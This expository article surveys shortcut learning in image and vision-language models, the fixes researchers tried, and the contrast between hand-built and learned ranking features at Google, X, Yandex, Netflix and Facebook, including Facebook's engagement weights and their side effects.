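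The study appeared six years after the Toronto network won the ImageNet contest. That network also preferred texture, but nobody had a reason to look for the preference because accuracy was high. Whether it counts as a shortcut depends on what developers intended, a point also made in the 2020 account. A classifier that labels close-ups of animal skin may need little besides texture, but one that must recognise animals in fog or in drawings needs shape.

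### The same problem with engineered features

All of these failures involve learned features, but researchers were already studying dataset bias when vision systems used engineered ones. A year before the Toronto result, *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) compared popular image collections by how recognisable each one was and how well a classifier trained on one worked on another. To test recognisability, Torralba and Efros invented a game in which a person or program sees an image and names the collection it came from. The game covered twelve collections, including ImageNet and PASCAL 2007, so random guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

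The collections were easy to tell apart, and object classifiers trained on one were often much less accurate on another. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) lists the main causes that Torralba and Efros named. Collectors favour certain cameras, viewpoints and lighting. They label similar images differently, or give very different images the same label. Their collections also include different sets of other categories, so the things a classifier must distinguish an object from vary between collections. None of these causes depends on how a program computes its features.

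Torralba and Efros complained that researchers made virtually no effort in published papers to compare algorithms across image collections, and their project page later listed the few papers that did. The pneumonia study applied the same kind of test to X-rays seven years after Torralba and Efros's paper.

A second group found a shortcut in one particular classifier. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared a Fisher-vector classifier, which used hand-designed measurements of image patches, with a neural network on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that starts from a classifier's score and divides it among the pixels. If a unit carries a relevance of 8, and two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its sum, the method passes 6 back to one and 2 to the other. It repeats this down to the pixels, and in the basic version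 the pixel values add up to the score:

Σ Rₚ = f(x)

A heatmap of the values shows which parts of a photograph supported the classification. The table gives each system's average precision and what mainly supported its classifications.

| Category | Fisher vector | Neural network | Main support for the Fisher-vector verdict | Main support for the network's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% | Copyright tag in the lower left corner | Horse and rider |
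| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% | Water below the boat | The boat |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% | Wool texture, with some grass | Outline of the sheep |

The Fisher-vector classifier and the neural network scored almost equally well on horses, but the Fisher-vector classifier treated a copyright tag found on many of the horse photographs as evidence of a horse. In a follow-up, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported that about a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. Removing it considerably weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's evidence for a horse but barely changed the network's prediction. Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's answer from car to horse.

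The collection contained 9,963 images and had been in use for eight years when the 2015 study appeared, and nobody had noticed the tag. The tag therefore took longer to discover than either X-ray shortcut, and longer than the six years it took to measure the texture preference. The engineered formula did not help anyone foresee the shortcut either, because the weight given to patches with lettering was set during training.

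The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that seemed to understand questions, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts. Investigators found that he was responding to the questioners' faces and could not answer when he did not see them.

The network's better behaviour could be partly or entirely due to its training data rather than its learned features. Bach and colleagues trained the Fisher-vector classifier only on PASCAL VOC 2007, but they started with a network already trained on ImageNet and adjusted it on PASCAL VOC 2012. The network had therefore seen far more photographs without the tag. The experiment shows that engineered features did not prevent shortcuts, but it cannot establish that learned features make them less likely.

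The sheep result also appears to conflict with the later finding that networks prefer texture. Bach and colleagues suggest this is because their network received small images in which wool was hard to detect. The network's design also came from the same generation as AlexNet, which had the weakest preference for texture of the four networks Geirhos and colleagues tested.

Learned features may still have made some shortcuts easier to exploit. A pneumonia network can combine faint differences in scanning and image processing that no engineer would have thought to measure. A classifier that used HOG or Fisher vectors might have missed some of them, but Zech and colleagues did not test one, so the size of any such effect is unknown. The closest comparison is the logistic regression that DeGrave and colleagues used, which was no better protected against shortcuts, but its inputs were features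 that a network had learned from ImageNet.

### Looking for cues that nobody suspects

Someone found the copyright tag by looking at a heatmap and wondering why the corner was bright. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that inspecting heatmaps one at a time is laborious and does not scale. They developed spectral relevance analysis, which computes a heatmap for every image in a category and groups similar ones automatically, so a person has to examine only the groups. For horses it found four groups, which showed a horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag on upright photographs, and a tag on wide ones.

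The procedure also revealed a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepted only square images, so the team had padded the photographs at their borders. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to associate that pattern with aeroplanes. Changing the padding method strongly affected its predictions. The researchers had earlier examined heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye and missed the shortcut.

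The same team, working on the same photographs, found a shortcut in the engineered pipeline with ordinary heatmaps but needed an additional tool to find the one in the network. Two cases are too few to conclude that shortcuts in networks are generally harder to see. The team had also introduced the padding cue themselves, in a data preparation step they added for technical reasons.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanation tools would reveal a network's reliance on a cue to someone who did not know to look for it. They planted cues in training images so that they knew which networks relied on them. They tried methods that highlight influential parts of an image, methods that measure dependence on concepts named by people, and methods that rank the training examples behind a decision.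 These were ineffective for unknown cues, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. The highlighting methods could also suggest that a network relied on a cue when it did not.

This finding fits the X-ray studies. Zech and colleagues described heatmaps as inexact and discovered the inverted colours by looking through the images. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps to form hypotheses, which they checked by swapping parts of images. A developer who already suspects the side markers can test them in an afternoon, but one with no suspicion may learn little from a heatmap of the lungs and the image border.

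### Repairs and how well they held

Researchers proposed repairs before learned features became standard. Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, gave each collection its own set of weights, made up of a part common to all collections and a part specific to that one:

wᵢ = w + Δᵢ

If an edge pattern helps to identify cars in every image collection, training should capture it in the shared weights, w. If it helps in only one collection, training should capture it in that collection's separate weights, Δ, which developers can leave out when they apply the classifier elsewhere. The method needs several collections that do not all share the same bias. Khosla and colleagues left open whether anyone could build an unbiased collection.

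Another repair gives more weight to rare combinations of label and cue during training. Suppose 950 of 1,000 cow photographs show grass and 50 show a beach. A classifier that detects only grass is wrong on 5% of them, which may look acceptable. If training gives the two groups equal total weight, the same classifier has an error of 50%, which pushes it strongly toward other features. Developers have to know the cue and label the groups for at least some of the photographs. The method also fails when a group is empty. In the COVID-19 collections, every positive case came from one source, so there were none from the other source to weight more heavily.

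Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a network so that its output would not depend on whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from the front or from the back. Hospitals often use the front-to-back view for patients who are too ill to stand, so the view is a cue to the diagnosis. The network did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary network or earlier methods of handling such cues. This method also requires somebody to identify the cue beforehand, and it works only for that cue.

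Retraining only the last layer takes much less work. Developers keep all the learned features and refit the final weighted sum on a modest set of images in which the cue and the label no longer go together. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) argues for retraining the last layer. The method can work only if the earlier layers already contain the intended feature. For example, a network that has been relying on grass must also have features that respond to cows. Developers could repair an engineered pipeline in a similar way, since its last step was also a weighted sum.

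A repair may also shift the problem to another cue. Li and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that when images contain several shortcuts, methods that reduce reliance on one can increase reliance on another. The invoice filter failed in a similar way when it let fake invoices through after its repair. A good result on the targeted cue is therefore weak evidence that a repair will last.

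Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape in 81% of the conflict cases, up from 22%. The table gives its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and its score as part of an object detector on PASCAL VOC 2007.

| Training images | Correct first guess on ImageNet | Detection score |
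|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Repainted only | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Ordinary and repainted | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Ordinary and repainted, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

The network that chose shape 81% of the time trained only on repainted photographs, and it lost 16 points of accuracy. A different network, which finished its training on ordinary photographs, had the best accuracy, but its scores do not show whether it kept the preference for shape. Together, the two results therefore do not establish that a network can learn to prefer shape without losing accuracy.

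The network trained on repainted photographs did, however, withstand noise, changes of contrast and most other distortions better than the one trained on ordinary photographs, although its training images included none of these distortions. It was more sensitive to blurring, perhaps because paintings contain many sharp edges. Training on both kinds of image reduced the error score on a separate set of 15 distortions from 76.7 to 69.3.

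Better data collection prevents shortcuts that later repairs cannot remove. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check COVID-19 X-ray collections for particular cues, using models trained to detect only sharpness or only contrast. These models could separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. One of the three, BIMCV, supplied the positive Spanish X-rays in the study by DeGrave and colleagues, where they were combined with negative cases from elsewhere. Networks trained on that combination failed on outside data. The sharpness and contrast models also covered only two cues, so a collection that passes both tests may still contain other shortcuts.

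### Vision-language models

Newer systems answer questions about images in ordinary language instead of choosing from a fixed list of categories. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) introduced a test of 124 misleading cues, each of which often accompanies an answer but does not justify it. The paper tested 15 large vision-language models, and even the best available at the time frequently relied on such cues.

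The researchers then trained models further on synthetic examples. The models improved on patterns they had not seen, which is better than a repair that covers one cue. But their overall performance fell, and the researchers suggest that the models may rely on shortcuts for part of their ordinary accuracy. Developers have released much stronger models since mid-2025, so these results are a baseline and do not measure the systems now in use.

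Recent work still treats the problem as open. *SPELUNKA* (2026), a framework for finding unexpected associations in vision-language models, notes that these models remain prone to spurious correlations, and cites a 2025 study in which the consequences included harmful content in response to unsafe prompts. Earlier detection methods look for groups of images on which a model does badly at a defined classification task, so they need a task and correct answers, which many uses of vision-language models lack. Dammu and Shah (2023) produced heatmaps of suspicious regions without labelled images, but their method did not give the regions names that developers could use. SPELUNKA aims to supply those names without specifying a task in advance.

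## Ranking features: kept by hand at Google Search, removed at X

Most image researchers gave up engineered features within two years of the 2012 ImageNet contest, but Google's search engineers kept most of theirs. HJ Kim, who has worked on ranking there since at least 2008, said they did so because engineered features are easier to fix. His explanation appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's call notes, *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). The department's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) covers some of the same topics. Both sets of notes became exhibits in the US government's antitrust case over Google Search.

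### How Google's engineers build a signal

Google's engineers call a ranking feature a signal. According to Kim, they collect data such as page text, clicks and the verdicts of human raters, choose a curve, and work out where its threshold should lie. A common choice is the sigmoid, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the raw measurement, m the midpoint at which the signal reaches one half, and k the steepness. For example, x could be the number of seconds a user stays on a page before going back to the results, which Kim lists among the three fundamental measurements. With k = 0.1, two possible midpoints give these values:

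| Time on page | Midpoint at 30 seconds | Midpoint at 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 30 seconds | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 50 seconds | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Suppose the midpoint is 30 seconds and a good currency converter answers its users in 10 seconds, so the page scores 0.12. An engineer can raise its score to 0.50 by moving the midpoint to 10 seconds. But the same change narrows the gap between the scores of a 30-second page and a 50-second page from 0.38 to 0.10, which weakens the signal for ordinary searches. The engineer would have to limit the change to certain queries, and Kim said that finding the right limits is difficult.

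Google uses more than 100 raw signals. Nayak explained that engineers combine them into a few top-level signals by adding their logarithms, each with a weight:

S = w₁ log r₁ + w₂ log r₂ + …

Suppose the weights are 2 and 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. A page with raw signals of 8 and 4 scores 2 × 3 + 2 = 8, and a page with 2 and 16 scores 2 × 1 + 4 = 6. The first page leads by 2 because it gains 4 points on the first signal and loses 2 on the second. An internal Google debugger lists each result's score on every top-level signal, and an engineer can pick any two results and see where they differ.

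Kim said that engineers fit the numbers in most of these signals by running a regression, though in the extreme case an engineer picks the midpoint by looking at the data. Most of Google's "hand-crafted" signals are therefore learned components whose form a person chose, much like SpamAssassin's rules with their optimised scores. The part that merges the signals into a final score also seems to have been an early use of machine learning at Google, although redactions hide its name and how engineers trained it. In practice, the signals differ from a neural network because each probably has only a few fitted numbers, and somebody decided what each number stands for.

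### RankBrain, DeepRank and the evidence on repair

Kim made an exception for RankBrain and DeepRank, which rely on trained language models. DeepRank uses BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. Nayak said that Google could break DeepRank's output into parts that resembled the traditional signals, and that ranking improved when engineers used DeepRank and those signals together. A related system, eDeepRank, is also meant to split model-based signals into components that engineers can follow, though Kim said he knew little about its details. Splitting the output helps an engineer find which part of a score is wrong. But a network still computes each part, and a part that usually behaves like a familiar signal may not do so on unusual pages.

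Nayak also described RankEmbed, which Kim did not mention as an exception. It turns the query and the page into two lists of numbers, multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products. It is fast and does well on common queries but can do badly on rare ones. Google's engineers know this even though they can't interpret the network's weights, so they can test rare queries or give other signals more influence on them.

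Kim said that Microsoft, unlike Google, builds very complex systems with machine learning, so its engineers struggle to know where to look when something breaks. He added that deep learning had made this worse. The notes give no example of a fault that Microsoft failed to fix, and no repair times for either company. Kim was also speaking for Google in a lawsuit in which the court was considering whether to make it share data with competitors. Both engineers argued that competitors could use such data to copy signals that had taken Google years of work, and stressing skilled manual labour suited that argument. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Engineer Cites Complexities Around AI Algorithms Explaining Themselves* (2017) offers some support from outside the case. It quotes Paul Haahr, another senior ranking engineer, as writing that the problems of explaining AI systems were "coming up at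 work every day", though he did not say how often they delayed a repair.

The notes also describe failures of the hand-made signals. One early signal compared how often users saw a link with how often they clicked it. Users click links near the top more readily, so the signal would have kept high-placed links high whether or not they were better, and an engineer had to build a version that corrected for position. Another signal judged a page partly by how many other pages linked to it. Content farms, which Kim said paid students 50 cents an article, exploited Google's ranking with thousands of worthless pages. Nayak said others had reported that Google returned a Holocaust denier's page as the top result for "did the Holocaust occur".

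Readable formulas did little to help engineers foresee failures in these cases, and at least one failure reached the public before engineers caught it. The formulas probably helped engineers find the cause. But Nayak described the usual repair as working out what information the signals lack and adding it, which takes far more work than moving a midpoint. Kim founded Google's page quality team about 17 years before the call, in response to content farms, and he said people still complain about quality more than anything else. Spammers adapt to each repair, so a learned ranker might have done no better.

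Google may not keep this arrangement. Nayak said the company was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with language models taking a larger role.

### What X removed and what it kept

By contrast, X, the social network formerly called Twitter, says in the description of its published feed code that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system" (X, 2026). According to the commentary *x just open sourced its algorithm*, different teams built the previous system over a decade, with hundreds of engineered features. In the new system, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes in a user's past likes, replies and other actions and predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on a new post. The post's score is a weighted sum of these predictions.

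Several hand-written rules remain around the transformer.

| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| Ten filters before scoring | Remove duplicates, old posts, posts already seen, muted keywords, blocked authors and other ineligible posts |
| Author diversity | Lowers the score of each further post by the same author |
| Out-of-network adjustment | Changes the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow |
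| Two filters after selection | Remove deleted posts, spam and gore, and repeated branches of one conversation |

*[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, based on a reading of the code, explains the two adjustments. One lowers the scores of further posts by the same author exponentially, down to a floor. The other multiplies the score of an out-of-network post by a factor, 0.7 in the article's example. A post that scores 10 from an account the user doesn't follow therefore counts as 7 and ranks below a followed account's post that scores 8. Developers can change either rule without retraining the network.

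X kept rules mainly where users expect certainty. Someone who has blocked an account expects to see none of its posts, and a network that predicts a very low chance of engagement cannot guarantee that. The claim that X removed hand-designed features needs some qualification. The May 2026 update added steps that fetch engagement counts, language codes and mutual-follow scores for each post, but X's overview does not explain whether the ranking network uses them or only other parts of the pipeline, such as the filters, do. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, a developer's reading of the code, describes a step that guesses the viewer's gender and attaches a confidence score. Anyone can find such a step by reading the code, but its effect on a ranking depends on trained weights.

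Outsiders have had limited means of testing those effects. When X first released the code in January 2026, it left out the trained model and its training data, and called the code only "representative" of what it ran internally (PPC Land, 2026). The May update included a small two-layer trained model, which let outsiders run the pipeline but not the production ranker.

X's developers said that dropping manual features made their data pipelines and serving systems much simpler. They gave no figures on debugging, but the transformer scores each post without access to the other candidates, which probably helps. An engineer investigating a strange ranking can rescore one post alone and get the same predictions. The 15 predictions also work a little like Google's top-level signals, because they show whether a post ranked high for expected replies or expected clicks. Google's engineers can then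 inspect the raw signals behind a top-level signal, whereas X's predictions come directly from the network.

### Single models at Yandex Music and Netflix

X still uses separate models to find posts and to rank them. Netflix and the Russian service Yandex Music have tested single models that do both jobs. The *Sona Technical Report* (Sona Team, 2026) describes Yandex Music's model. Its encoder reads up to 8,192 past events, such as plays, skips and likes. A decoder then generates candidates as short codes, each standing for one or more tracks, and a final module ranks the tracks. This module was trained to imitate a larger ranking model that needed too much computation to run for every user.

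*GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a Netflix model that builds a whole homepage. The model treats each row, such as Korean TV shows, and each title as a single symbol, and generates the page one symbol at a time.

| | Sona | GenPage |
|---|---|---|
| What it replaced | More than 15 candidate generators, a pre-ranker and a ranker with hundreds of features | Separate models for rows and titles, and much of the feature engineering |
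| Live test | 7 days, with 15% of users in each group | 14 days, five versions against the existing system |
| Main result | 4.53% more active users | Up to 0.24% more on Netflix's main engagement measure |
| What people still specified | Hard business rules | Business rules, existing candidate lists, summaries of long histories |
| Side effect | Recommendations covered less of the catalogue | Unplanned changes in the mix of titles |

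Neither team intended its side effect. At Netflix, the new model changed the balance between new and established titles, series and films, and titles with higher and lower engagement quality. Wang and colleagues suspect that it personalises more precisely and so exposes flaws in the reward system kept from the old model, but they had not yet established the cause. Yandex's developers held back from full deployment partly to investigate the loss of coverage and run a test lasting several months.

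Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues (2026) described a related Yandex model in *Gryphon-v2* and said they had not evaluated coverage of rarely played tracks, artist diversity, novelty or concentration of exposure. Their live test, on 8% of users in each group, has the same results as the fourth of Sona's five experiments, so it is almost certainly the same test and adds no independent evidence. Their offline results do show how hard it is to predict such a model's behaviour. On a test of ordering logged recommendations, the new model scored 0.589 and the existing ranker 0.614, yet the new model did better with live users. The offline comparison was unequal because the existing ranker had learned from a year of data and the new model from two weeks. The logs also contain only tracks that the old system had selected, so the test gives little information about tracks that only the new model would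 pick.

Hand-written rules can also survive in the training data. Yandex's old recommender never puts two tracks by the same artist in one response. The developers collected more than 200 million pairs of related tracks from its responses, added 20 million same-artist pairs from listening logs, and used these pairs to help learn Sona's codes. Changing the old rule would therefore also change Sona's training data, and nothing in Sona's own design would show the connection.

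Netflix enforces its rules while the model generates a page, using a program that lists the symbols the rules allow at each step and blocks the rest. If the model scores a drama 3.1 and a comedy 2.4 while filling the comedy row, the program blocks the drama and the model picks the comedy. Wang and colleagues explain that training can encourage a model to follow such rules but cannot guarantee it. Developers can easily fix a wrong rule by editing the list. They can't fix the changed balance between series and films this way, because no such list controls it. They plan to find out what drives the change and, where appropriate, to tune inherited parts such as the reward system, which supplies the training signal.

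People still choose the inputs to these models, too. When Wang and colleagues gave their model richer information about each user, its training loss fell by about 6.9%, compared with 1.3% when they made the model seven and a half times larger. The two experiments were not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of feature engineering has moved into choosing and encoding the inputs.

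None of the three companies reported how long engineers took to find or fix faults before and after the change. Replacing a dozen models with one removes places where a fault can go unnoticed, as a stale data table did at Google Play for six months. It may also spread faults faster. Sona's training system passes a new listening event into the live model in a median of 45 minutes, and a logging error could reach the model just as quickly.

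### Reinforcement learning and lost candidates

Neither live test used reinforcement learning, although Netflix's developers consider it key to their approach's full potential. Other companies already use it. The model proposes several items for a user, and training raises the score of the one the user chose next and lowers the others. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, found that this training improves the first few recommendations but damages the rest of the list, which matters because many such models pass hundreds of candidates to a second ranker.

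They scored every item in the catalogue for every test user on five collections of Amazon reviews. For office products, the table gives the share of users whose next purchase was among the model's top recommendations.

| Model | Top 5 | Top 50 | Top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 13.42% | 25.73% | 52.84% |
| After reinforcement learning | 14.13% | 24.22% | 47.69% |
| After, with the repair | 14.41% | 26.27% | 52.14% |

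The usual evaluation covers only about ten results, so it would not have shown the loss. Several industrial teams had reported isolated signs of it, but Chen and colleagues believe they were the first to study it systematically.

They traced the cause to the training rule. Each user's record has only one next purchase, so the rule penalises every other proposal, even sensible ones. In a simplified version, the model proposes 16 items, and the purchased item gets 1 and the others 0. The program subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the purchased item +3.87 and each of the others −0.26. If the model proposes black ink for 42 similar users and two of them buy it, its total is 2 × 3.87 − 40 × 0.26, or about −2.7. Because the network generalises, black ink's score also falls for similar users who would have bought it, and it drops out of their lists.

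Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the penalties. The loss disappeared, and so did the gain at the top. With only the penalties left, the top-500 figure for office products fell by about 20 points. Their repair keeps the penalties and adds one term to the training objective. It takes 16 items that the model did not propose to the user and penalises any change in their relative scores since before reinforcement learning:

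loss = original loss + 0.1 × KL(q₀ ‖ q)

KL measures how far the new distribution of scores over those items, q, has moved from the old one, q₀. The repair kept the gain at the top on all five collections and restored the top-500 figure to its earlier level or slightly above on four of them. On the fifth, office products, it recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points lost.

This is a harder case for Kim's view than his own comparison with Microsoft. The researchers found and fixed a fault in a 1.5-billion-parameter network without reading its weights, because the fault lay in a formula that people had written. Before reinforcement learning began, they could identify from the model which users were likely to lose most. But finding and fixing the fault took a research project with controlled experiments, and a Google engineer with a debugger and one suspicious curve would have had an easier job. The repair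 has not yet been tested on live users. The catalogues held between 3,459 and 18,357 items, and Chen and colleagues leave tests at industrial scale, with a second ranker in place, to future work.

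## Engagement objectives in recommender systems and their unforeseen effects

Social media feeds, like the recommenders that Chen and colleagues studied, depend partly on a formula that people wrote. In a feed, this formula uses the models' predictions to rank posts. The best-documented failures of feed ranking involve the formula and how publishers and politicians responded to it.

### From time order to a weighted sum

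A feed that shows the newest posts first needs no predictions. Facebook's News Feed, which started in September 2006, soon had to be more selective, and at first staff set its ranking by hand. In MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead*, Facebook product executive Chris Cox recalls that he and a colleague turned "knobs" in response to angry emails, showing a few more photos or a few fewer stories from apps.

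Facebook then ranked posts with a formula called EdgeRank, which used affinity (how close the user was to the author), weight (what kind of action people had taken on the post) and decay (how old the post was). In its usual public form, it multiplied the three for each action and added up the results, so an engineer could work out a ranking on paper. By about 2011 Facebook had moved to machine learning. Lars Backstrom, who managed the ranking engineers, later estimated that the new model contained as many as 100,000 weights.

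Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?*, describe the later system from inside the company. A user typically has more than a thousand posts waiting. A small model cuts these to about 500, and larger neural networks then estimate, for each post, how likely this user is to like it, comment on it or share it. The program combines the estimates into one score and sorts the posts. A last pass applies rules about variety, so that the user does not see several videos in a row. The core of the score is a weighted sum like the mail filter's, with predictions in place of features:

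score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the value the company puts on that action. Training produces the probabilities from records of users' past actions. People choose the w's, which number a few dozen at most and are separate from Backstrom's 100,000 learned weights.

Suppose a user has two posts waiting, a friend's dog photo and an article about a political scandal. The models predict a 20% chance that she will like the photo and a 1% chance that she will comment on it. For the article, they predict a 4% chance of a like, a 6% chance of an "angry" reaction and a 1% chance of a comment. A like is worth 1 point and a comment 30. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), in the Washington Post, reported that Facebook gave the angry reaction four different weights between 2017 and 2020.

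| Weight on "angry" | Dog photo | Scandal article | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2017) | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.04 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.64 | Article |
| 4 (2018) | 0.50 | 0.04 + 0.24 + 0.30 = 0.58 | Article |
| 1.5 (2020) | 0.50 | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.30 = 0.43 | Photo |
| 0 (September 2020) | 0.50 | 0.04 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.34 | Photo |

The order flips when the weight falls below about 2.7. The predictions are the same in every row, so no model has to be retrained. In SpamAssassin, by contrast, people wrote the rules and an optimiser set the weights.

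Twitter published the engagement weights in its ranking formula in 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called this a first for a major platform. The released code did not include the weights, because Twitter changed them too often and stored them separately. In the worked example in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a like counted 0.5 and a reply 13.5, so one expected reply was worth 27 expected likes. X kept this kind of formula when it removed its hand-built features.

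Anyone can read these weights, but their effects are harder to work out. Narayanan cites a rule that multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Those posts did not necessarily get two to four times as many readers, because reach depends on which posts compete and how users respond. The increase could have been smaller or larger, and only Twitter could run the experiments to find out.

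### How Facebook chose the 2018 weights

Comments, likes, reshares and original posts on Facebook all fell through 2017. Facebook's data scientists never established why, although they suspected that professionally made video was crowding out posts by friends. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site.

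Much of what happened next is public because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to regulators and Congress in 2021. Metz used them in a CNN article, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, to reconstruct how staff chose the weights. The News Feed team adopted the new goal in November 2017 and had a little over a month to decide how much a like should count relative to a comment.

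The staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who had interacted with them than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. The staff also studied experiments in which some people's posts received a few extra likes or comments, and estimated how many more original posts those people would then write. The resulting scale applied to the first half of 2018.

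| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). A multiplier then adjusted the points for the relationship between the users, 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers, so a significant comment from a stranger earned 9 points. Published versions of the scale differ in their middle values. CBS News listed ordinary comments at 15 points, and the Wall Street Journal report described below listed some event replies at 5 and others at 30.

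The scale therefore combined survey measures of what people found meaningful with experimental measures of what made them post more, which was the company's problem at the time. The two measures conflicted over reshares, which respondents valued little but which earned five to 30 times as many points as a like. The scale would also have given an insult as many points as a thoughtful comment of the same length. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the staff's account did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

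Facebook told Metz that "significant" internal and external research had led to MSI and that it had tested three strengths of the scale on some users before launch. It also said that MSI was not a "sea change", because ranking already took likes, comments and shares into account. The emoji weight of 5, which dates from 2017, is consistent with that claim. The tests could measure how users reacted to a different feed over a short period, but not what publishers would do once they had learned which posts it favoured.

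### What Facebook's staff found

The change worked by Facebook's own measures. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report by Hagey and Horwitz, describes tests from August 2018 in which the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances.

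The first problems with Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) metric were commercial. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook had identified 11 countries where the company mixed MSI with more video. In surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook executive that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But in November a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when their comments were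 more negative. The researcher also checked 13 other popular publishers and domains and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

Political parties also adapted to the change. Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had led it to increase the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own explanations, and parties that campaign negatively have an interest in blaming Facebook. An outside firm, Constella Intelligence, measured a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence, so the figure cannot isolate the effect of ranking.

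The staff mainly blamed reshares. One component, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if the models predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Internal researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. The models may have predicted these comments and shares quite accurately, and the trouble came from the value people had assigned to them in the score.

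### Four years of adjustments

Facebook adjusted the system repeatedly.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Weight of every reaction emoji cut from 5 to 4 |
| April 2019 | Demotion of posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions, with unknown effects |
| Spring 2020 | Downstream MSI removed for posts about civic matters and health |
| 2020 | Weight of every reaction emoji cut to 1.5 |
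| September 2020 | "Angry" cut to 0, "love" and "sad" set at 2, single-character comments no longer counted |
| January 2021 | Weight on live video, until then as high as 600, capped at 60 |
| August 2021 | Wider tests that gave less emphasis to predicted comments and shares on political posts |

Facebook's angry reaction is the best-documented case. When Facebook raised the weight of emoji reactions, an employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed lower weights that summer, but managers rejected a worldwide change at the last minute. Staff eventually narrowed the choice to 0 or 0.5 and asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public. Facebook cut the weight to zero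 more than a year after the first proposal. Users then saw less misinformation and less violent content, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* accused the Washington Post of misinforming readers about these weights. The aggregate figures that Merrill and Oremus printed give some support to a more modest reading, that the weight on "angry" mattered mainly for the minority of posts that attracted many angry clicks. In a typical week users clicked "like" 63 billion times, "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. With likes worth one point and the other two worth five, likes earned 63 billion points, love 55 billion and angry about 2 billion, so anger made up little of the total score on Facebook. The posts that attracted many angry clicks were also the most likely to contain misinformation.

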